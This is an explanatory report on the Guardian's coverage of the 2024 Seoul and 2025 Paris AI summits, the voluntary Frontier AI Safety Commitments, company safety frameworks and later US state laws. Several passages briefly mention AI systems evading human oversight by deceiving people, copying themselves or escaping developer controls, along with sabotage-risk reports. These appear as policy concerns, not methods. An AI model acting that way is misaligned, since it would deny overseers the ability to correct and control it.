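# The Guardian's coverage of the Seoul and Paris AI summits

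## The two summits and what the Guardian published about them

The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, reported on the international AI summits in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. In Seoul, 16 AI organisations, most of them companies, promised to limit severe risks from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final declaration. The summits started lasting arguments about whether the Seoul promises restrain the organisations that made them, and whether Paris marked a retreat from AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

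### The summit series

The series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, an estate in England. The attending governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to identify AI safety risks of shared concern. The meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Three more summits have followed.

| Summit | Date | Hosts | Who took part |
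|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 29 governments and a handful of AI companies |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Leaders of ten countries, ministers from 27, the European Union and AI companies |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries |
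| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | Delegations from over 100 countries, with more than 20 heads of state |

Switzerland is to host the next one, in Geneva in 2027.

The Seoul and Paris summits differed in size and subject. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* announced talks on AI safety and on what the most advanced models might become capable of. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the event as a "mini summit", held partly online alongside a second conference with mostly the same participants. For Paris, the French organisers widened the agenda to include economic opportunity, jobs and the environment, and invited far more people.

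The signatories have changed too. China signed at Bletchley Park, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that it did not join the Seoul Declaration. The Chinese start-up Zhipu AI was still among the organisations that made promises in Seoul. China then signed in Paris, where the US and the UK did not.

None of the resulting documents is legally binding. A treaty binds a state because its government consents to a legal obligation, usually by ratifying the text. In a summit declaration, governments state common aims without accepting such an obligation, so a government that later ignores the declaration breaks no law. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the Bletchley Declaration, the ministerial statement from Seoul and the Paris statement as "voluntary outcomes".

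The same list includes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the 16 organisations made in Seoul and four more joined later. SecurityWeek called them non-binding and cited as a precedent the voluntary safeguards, brokered by the White House, that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had accepted the year before. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, said in the technology site TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* that he had seen no mention of consequences for organisations that fail to follow through.

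Because no court or regulator enforces these texts, the main consequence of refusing to sign one, or of breaking a promise in it, is public criticism. Most people learn of either from the news, so press coverage of the summits matters more than it would if the texts were treaties.

### The Guardian's articles

The Guardian began over two centuries ago as the Manchester Guardian and now runs one of the largest English-language news websites. Its politics are left of centre. Dan Milmo, who reported on the Paris summit, is its global technology editor, according to Bridgehead Communications' profile *Dan Milmo*. According to a less substantial source, Live Forever Club's *Dan Milmo*, he joined the newspaper in 2000 and took his present post in September 2021, after covering transport, media and industry.

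The known articles on the two summits, in order of date, are:

- 21 May 2024: *First companies sign up to AI safety standards on eve of Seoul summit*
- 28 May 2024: an edition of the newspaper's technology newsletter, TechScape
- 10 February 2025: Dan Milmo, *"Engine of inequality"*
- 11 February 2025: Dan Milmo, *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on "inclusive" AI*
- 14 February 2025: Dan Milmo, *Global disunity, energy concerns and the shadow of Musk*

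The Guardian may well have published more articles than these. This account relies on outlets and organisations that credited or cited the articles, not on the Guardian's own text. That is enough to establish some of what the newspaper reported and whom its journalists quoted, but not to judge tone or emphasis.

Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the Seoul commitments in a comment to the Guardian that TechRepublic repeated. She thought it "problematic" that companies should decide for themselves what is dangerous and what to do about it. Guardian readers therefore learned of the commitments and the main objection to them at about the same time.

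Milmo's article of 10 February covered the opening of the Paris summit, where Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy, acknowledged that AI's environmental course was unsustainable. The headline took a phrase from Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global Union, who warned that productivity gains from AI could make the technology another engine of inequality. The article of 14 February drew lessons from the whole summit. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, described the Guardian's account as one of sharp exchanges and diplomatic snubs, and said its subjects included American criticism of China, Europe's approach to regulation and the absence of Elon Musk.

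### How the reporting travelled

Several specialist outlets relied on the Guardian when reporting on the summits. DeepLearning.AI, an education company founded by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, credited the newspaper at the start of *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, which described the agreements among governments and the promises of the 16 organisations. It named 12 of the 16 and left out the Chinese company Zhipu AI, while noting that China had not joined the governments' agreement on risk thresholds, so a reader could easily conclude that nobody from China had signed anything. DeepLearning.AI also welcomed what it saw as government leaders' lack of interest in "science-fiction risks" such as an AI takeover. Nothing suggests that this view came from the Guardian.

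News of the refusals in Paris spread in much the same way. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* credited the Guardian with reporting that the two governments had not signed. eWeek, an American technology publication, did the same in a short article that credited the newspaper three times, once for the content of a public speech by US Vice President JD Vance.

Silicon UK and eWeek both drew on the Guardian but quoted different explanations for the British decision. Silicon UK quoted a government spokesperson who said the text lacked clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. eWeek left out that objection and quoted a representative of the prime minister, who said Britain signs only what serves its national interests.

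The retellings also differed over the number of signatories. eWeek reported 60 countries and Silicon UK 60 signatories, while the published list contains 58 countries plus bodies such as the European Commission and the African Union Commission. This small discrepancy is a reason to take figures from the summit documents and to use the retellings only as evidence of what the Guardian reported.

The Guardian also carried other people's statements. On the day of the refusal, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, issued a press release arguing that the government risked its credibility as a leader in trustworthy AI. The charity records in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the Guardian, the BBC and Computer Weekly all reported its statement. The criticism therefore reached a wide public through several newsrooms, which makes it hard to separate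 the Guardian's influence on opinion about the refusal from that of other outlets.

### Political leaning and news about AI

Many accounts trace back to one left-leaning newspaper, which matters if a newspaper's politics affect its reporting on AI. Research has only partly established how much they do.

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the 12,385 articles that reported harms from AI and to sort those harms into seven categories, such as misuse by malicious actors, discrimination, and failures of AI systems themselves. The researchers checked the model's output against samples they had labelled by hand.

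The Guardian supplied 803 of the 2,114 British articles on harms, or 38 per cent, against 288 from the Daily Telegraph and 191 from the Times. Only Forbes contributed more to the whole sample. The Guardian's total is high partly because the researchers could collect only pages that readers can open without paying, and the Guardian's website has no hard paywall. Its share is therefore weak evidence of how much it wrote on AI compared with its rivals.

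Misuse was the most common category in the British articles, at 38.0 per cent, just ahead of social, economic and environmental harm at 36.8 per cent. In the American articles, social, economic and environmental harm came first, ahead of misuse at 31.1 per cent. Failures of AI systems, which include dangerous capabilities and systems pursuing goals of their own, appeared in 18.9 per cent of the British articles. The Guardian must have influenced the British figures, given its weight in the sample, but Allaham and colleagues give no breakdown by newspaper.

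Their categories also can't isolate news about summits. Weak regulation is grouped with job losses and the energy use of data centres as a social and economic harm. An article about a government refusing to sign a declaration would probably have gone in that group, rather than with the safety risks the declaration was supposed to address. The sample covers the weeks around Seoul and ends four months before Paris.

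The team tested political leaning only for American outlets, because they trusted their own knowledge of the media there. Right-wing outlets differed most from the rest. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 per cent of their articles, compared with 36.7 per cent for left-wing outlets and 40.2 per cent, the highest share, for those slightly right of centre. Discrimination was more prominent on the right than on the left, at 36.1 per cent against 24.9, because right-wing outlets often reported alleged bias against conservatives. When covering failures of AI systems, right-wing outlets tended to write about catastrophe and loss of control, while left-wing outlets focused on unreliable products. If that pattern held in Britain, which nobody has shown, a left-leaning newspaper would be less likely than a right-wing one to raise alarm about extreme risks.

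Allaham and colleagues cite two earlier studies of British coverage. Brennen (2018) found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including national security and investment, while left-leaning ones stressed ethical questions such as discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins (2023) examined British headlines about ChatGPT and AI and found no strong polarisation. These findings are compatible, because Brennen's work predates ChatGPT and headlines have little room for the choices of topic and source that might reveal a leaning.

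*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study by Nguyen and Hekman (2024) of the New York Times and the Guardian. According to the review, the study found that left-leaning newspapers were more likely to focus on fairness and inequality, and centre-right ones on competitiveness and national leadership. However, the two newspapers it names are both left of centre, and the review does not make clear where the finding about centre-right newspapers comes from.

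Negative coverage of AI may also owe more to the general tone of news than to AI itself. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared news from North America, China, India and the Middle East, using language models to extract the lesson each article implied. Cautionary lessons were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after adjustment for the generally more negative tone of the North American articles. The North American newspapers were more negative about other subjects (40.8 per cent of articles) than about AI (33.1 per cent). The study includes no British newspapers and stops in September 2024. Still, it is a reason for care with any report that a summit failed, since journalists can be pessimistic out of habit.

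### The agreement with OpenAI

The Guardian's publisher also does business with companies its journalists cover. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, OpenAI (2025) announced a partnership with Guardian Media Group. ChatGPT would show attributed summaries of Guardian journalism, with links, and the publisher's staff would receive a business version of ChatGPT. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported that the Guardian would be paid for the use of its work.

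OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere were among the 16 organisations that made the Seoul commitments. The Guardian and other publishers sued Cohere on 13 February over the alleged unauthorised use of their articles, one day before the announcement of the Guardian's partnership with OpenAI.

There is no evidence that either step affected the coverage. The Seoul articles appeared about nine months before the partnership was announced, and two of the three known Paris articles also came out before the announcement, although the negotiations must have started sooner. Press Gazette listed other publishers with OpenAI agreements, including the Financial Times and News Corp, and others suing the company, including the New York Times. Readers looking for coverage of the summits would have found few large newspapers with no financial stake in the AI industry.

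## Whether the Seoul commitments restrain AI companies

Organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish rules for handling severe risks and to follow them. Most leading developers have since published such rules, but several have loosened theirs, and the commitments gave nobody the power to stop that. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now make parts of the promises compulsory.

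### What the organisations promised

The commitments fill about a page. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier AI. Eight numbered paragraphs then set out what each organisation promises to do.

| Paragraph | What the organisation promises | What it can decide for itself |
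|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks across a model's life, including before release | Whether to assess before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations ("as appropriate") |
| II | To set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models come | Where the thresholds lie, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
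| III | To explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds | Which mitigations to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, including, in the extreme, not developing or deploying the model at all | Whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To keep promises I to V, and to assign people and resources to the task | Who is responsible |
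| VII | To publish how it is carrying out the promises | What to withhold because publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance | Whether outsiders take part ("if at all") |

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the commitments and leaves companies freedom in how they apply them. Some of this freedom is reasonable, because methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024. The signatories cited the evolving science when they reserved the right to change their approach, and they agreed to publish their reasons for any change. They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which ought to rule out the vaguest thresholds.

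Paragraph IV is the strictest. Its promise not to develop or deploy a model has no exception for cost or for what competitors are doing.

### A model near a threshold

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One threshold in the policy concerned AI that can do AI research, because such a system could bring on every other danger sooner.

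Until February 2026, a model crossed that threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explained how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold. It admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out a crossing with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

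Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company replaced the entry-level threshold with a higher one, which applies to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic also dropped the promise of an affirmative case.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, then reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report cited a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, and the survey had problems with sample size, wording and framing. METR could publish this criticism but had no power to change the result.

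In November Anthropic reached the new threshold, at least by one measure. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two documents Anthropic issued a day apart. In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a stock-market filing the next day, it declared that the threshold had been met, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one judgement concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

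On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Throughout the year, Anthropic set the threshold, weighed the evidence and chose the consequence. It used that freedom to remove an obligation just as its models were getting close to triggering it, and later to hold models back.

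Anthropic's earlier handling of biological weapons risk is better evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025, before it had settled the question, and says it developed better filters for dangerous content to comply with its own policy.

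### The arguments in May 2024

The British government's case rested on the range of signatories. Its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, stressed that American, Chinese, European and Gulf companies had accepted the same terms, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called a "world first". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the AI company xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. On this view, companies first work out good practice voluntarily, and legislators can then require it.

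Yoshua Bengio supported the commitments in the same press release and particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe. But he said the promises would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute was less impressed. In the comment to the Guardian that TechRepublic repeated, she agreed that establishing norms was good but said the commitments needed "some teeth". She wanted regulation, and institutions that could draw the line from the perspective of the people affected by AI instead of the companies building it. Bennett and Bengio therefore wanted much the same remedy, but differed over how much the promises were worth in the meantime.

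An earlier pledge had already given some reason to doubt that the Seoul commitments would restrain companies. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

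### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit is the easiest to check, because it had a date. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. Ten had not fully kept the promise, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Six received an F, and the best grade, Anthropic's, was B-minus. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites the Midas Project's tracker and lists six companies as meeting the commitments in full, four as meeting them partly and six as falling short.

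Four more companies had joined three days before the deadline: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks from the twenty signatories.

| Home country | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
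| Canada | Cohere | |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |

IBM and Samsung are partial exceptions. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of such policies, notes that IBM has summarised its existing practices but has not published a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung has published one for AI that runs on its devices.

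The total does not seem to have changed much since. Williams and Freund also counted twelve companies in early 2026. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it is hardly neutral, but it is easy to check whether a company has published a framework.

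The British government had emphasised the international range of the signatories, but by the end of 2025 no Chinese signatory had published a framework, and neither had the only signatory from the European Union. The summit did not prompt all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs in 2023, but up to ten other companies, including large ones such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published rules they had not had before.

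### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework satisfies the commitments only if the framework covers what they require. METR found thresholds based on a model's capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had none.

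Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve would score 54 per cent, so a large part of the shortfall can't be due to the difficulty of the task.

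A company can score low without breaking the Seoul commitments, which demand far less than nuclear regulators do. The scores also rate what companies have written, and their conduct may be better or worse. The scores on individual criteria are more useful for judging restraint. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for defining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. But most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. An outsider can learn from such a framework who will make the decision, but cannot predict the decision or tell afterwards whether the company kept its word.

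### Broken and weakened promises

The signatories that missed the deadline broke a promise, and the eight in the right-hand column of the table had still not fully kept it ten months later. A breach of paragraph IV would be much harder to prove, because a company breaks it only by going ahead with a model it has itself judged too dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks had contained all the main elements.

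Anthropic's change attracted the most argument. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version contains no such pledge. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved some of the more demanding measures, including protection against the theft of its models by state-backed hackers, into the recommendations.

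Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise it, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to think the policy was more binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise from an AI company worthless.

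Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They feared that other companies would use it as an excuse, and that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred that it be honest about that rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing protections and had agreed to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Another argument for the change was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to notice danger, since declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very costly measures or a pause. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, which fits this argument, although its models had also become more capable by then.

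Whether Anthropic's rewrite of its policy broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. Signatories may change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained its changes at length. But signatories also committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold, and the text makes no exception for when rivals are less careful. On a strict reading, a company that makes its restraint depend on competitors has given up part of what it promised. The commitments don't name anyone to decide which reading is correct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, was the fourth revision since the rewrite.

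The companies' own explanation supports Bennett and Bengio. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow development without regulation. If they are right, no company could be expected to keep the most important Seoul promise on its own.

### The governments' plan for shared thresholds

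Governments could have supplied an outside standard. On the second day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, agreeing to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The United States signed, but China, which took part in the talks, did not. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes two kinds of capability that the signatories thought could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself autonomously. Governments were to work out proposals with companies, researchers and civil society for discussion ahead of the Paris summit.

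When METR compared the companies' frameworks at the end of 2025, each company still used its own thresholds. The official guidance METR compared them with came from the European Union and California, not from the Seoul governments. In February 2026 Anthropic was still recommending that third parties judge developers' safety arguments and that countries harmonise their standards.

This failure also weakened the companies' commitments. Under paragraph II, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government is party to. Without agreed thresholds, that clause has little to refer to, and the company sets its thresholds by its own judgement.

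### From promises to duties

American states have gone further than the Seoul governments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

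New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Seoul promise | Duty under state law |
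|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California and New York require one |
| Set thresholds | California requires developers to describe theirs, but lets them choose |
| Keep to the framework | California can fine a developer that does not |
| Explain whether outsiders check compliance | Illinois will require independent audits |

The laws match much of what supporters of the commitments predicted. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Hendrycks had expected roughly this path from voluntary practice to regulation. It is less clear how much of this is due to Seoul, since the first frameworks predate the summit.

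Bennett has also got part of what she asked for, since California can now fine at least the large developers for breaking promises that carried no penalty in 2024. But each developer still sets its own limits, and the risk of a fine for breaking them is a reason to write vaguer ones. Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it may still be able to withdraw without penalty a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

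## Whether Paris was a retreat from safety

The Paris summit gave much less attention to severe risks from AI than the earlier summits had. The United States and Britain refused to sign its statement, but this is weaker evidence of a retreat because the statement contained little about those risks. Since then Britain has kept its safety institute and called for international safeguards, while American policy has been inconsistent.

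### What the signatories agreed

On 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit (2025) issued its Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- uses of AI that benefit workers and labour markets
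- sustainability, for people and the planet
- international cooperation on governance

The practical measures concerned energy use, jobs and AI for the public interest. They included an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI's effects in the workplace.

In a separate paragraph, the signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety, commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Information integrity, which covers problems such as AI-generated falsehoods, is the only specific risk in that paragraph.

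The BBC's figure of 60 countries matches the published list only if the European Union and the African Union Commission count as countries. Other counts ranged from 57 states to 61 countries, perhaps because people used different versions of the list.

### Vance's speech

The US vice president, JD Vance, addressed the summit for about 15 minutes on the same day. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he began by saying that his subject was "AI opportunity", not the safety theme that had given the first summit its name.

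He then said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He added that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would favour uses of AI that made workers more productive instead of replacing them.

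Vance aimed much of the speech at Europe. He complained about what the EU's rules on online content and data protection cost American companies, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on them. He also said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and argued that those who most wanted strict safety rules were often established companies that stood to gain from them.

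Near the end of his speech, Vance said none of this meant that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He had also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep hostile states from acquiring dangerous capabilities. But he proposed nothing to reduce the risk that an AI system would itself behave dangerously.

Vance did not mention the Paris statement in his speech or directly explain why his government refused to sign it. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* noted that neither the US nor the UK had immediately given exact reasons for refusing. Jeni Tennison, head of the non-profit Connected by Data, told the magazine that the American refusal was unsurprising because the administration objected to terms such as "inclusive" and "equitable".

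### What the BBC, AP and Axios reported

News organisations reported the same two days differently. This comparison uses the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* and the Associated Press's *JD Vance says AI is "on par with the invention of the steam engine"* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025).

| Outlet | Main subject | British refusal | Warnings about AI |
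|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | The two refusals | Covered at length, with the government's reasons and British reactions | Mainly AI's energy use |
| AP | Vance's speech and the rivalry between the US, Europe and China | Not mentioned | A NATO admiral's fear of losing control |
| Axios | The optimistic mood | One sentence, which also covers the American refusal | Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and a union leader |

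AP called the Trump administration the "glaring outlier", which makes sense only if Britain is left out. Fortune posted AP's report at about 3pm London time, possibly before the British decision was widely known.

None of the three reported Vance's remark that safety still mattered. The BBC wrote that he had said pro-growth policies should take priority over safety. In the transcript he contrasted such policies with excessive regulation, although the BBC could fairly infer its version from his opening lines. Fortune's headline on the AP report credited Vance with a promise to cut red tape that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had made. Her promise shows that the wish for lighter regulation was not only American.

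The Guardian's choice of what to report seems to have been closer to the BBC's, since Silicon UK and eWeek both credited the Guardian with reporting the two refusals together. EnterpriseAM described the Guardian's later article as also covering the rivalry that AP had stressed.

A presenter on NPR, the American public radio network, most directly expressed the view that the summit and the refusals marked a retreat from AI safety. Introducing a report by Shivaram (2025), the presenter said the summit was becoming "less and less about safety".

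### The arguments over the refusals

Full Fact's warning about Britain's credibility is somewhat persuasive, because Britain had hosted the first summit and was now refusing a mild text that dozens of other countries had accepted. The charity works on misinformation, which falls under the only specific risk in the statement's safety paragraph. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

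Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement Anthropic published, but did not mention the refusals. He predicted that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. He thought international talks had to deal more fully with the use of AI to make weapons and the dangers of autonomous systems, and he wanted governments to make companies be transparent about their safety plans. Bengio made a similar complaint about the summit.

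Others used nearly the same phrase to mean something else. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp regretted that the summit had not challenged large technology companies' power or energy use. They lead AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems. Counting everyone the summit disappointed therefore overstates support for the view that it was a retreat from safety.

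Vance's supporters thought a change of subject was overdue. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of precautionary regulation, meaning rules that restrict a technology before anyone has shown it does harm. The institute argued that such rules also hurt Europe, because authoritarian states would fill the gap if Western companies were held back. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's approach a "much-needed paradigm shift".

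Vance's suspicion of established companies has some force, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, replied that big technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he agreed with Vance that European rules were excessive but thought Vance was wrong to treat concern about safety as mainly a scheme to benefit those companies.

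In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of the University of Oxford welcomed the statement's move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability, inclusion and work. Like Vance, they disliked safety as the main heading for AI policy, but they wanted democracies to regulate together. They also doubted his concern for competition, because taking it seriously would require strong action against monopolies.

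The British government objected that the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security, which had little in common with Vance's arguments. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the rest of the text. Wildeford, who worries about severe risks, thought the British objection was right and was glad that both countries had refused to sign.

UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, also supported the refusal. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to reconcile environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy. He cautiously welcomed the decision as a sign that Britain could still work closely with American partners. That is a solid commercial argument for companies that depend on American investment, customers or computing, but it has nothing to do with whether the statement would have made AI safer.

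### How much the statement offered on safety

The Paris statement was a step back from the earlier texts. At Bletchley Park, governments had warned of "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from AI that escapes human control. Wildeford pointed out that the Paris statement had no such warning. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report or the shared risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to discuss before Paris. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits.

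The Center for Strategic and International Studies reports in *France's AI Action Summit* that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the text because it found it vague and unambitious. Some of the people most worried about AI therefore wanted governments to refuse to sign, as Britain and the United States did.

The claim that Paris was a retreat from safety could mean two things. One is that the summit neglected safety, in which case the French hosts and the 58 countries that signed the statement share the responsibility. The other is that refusing to sign was the retreat, but that holds only if the statement contained something on safety worth defending, and it contained little. Signing would not have required anyone to test a model, set a threshold or report an incident.

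A narrower version of Full Fact's argument still holds. The signatories praised the two earlier summits, and Britain could have signed too while publishing its reservations. Its refusal may have reduced its influence, but Full Fact offered no evidence of how much.

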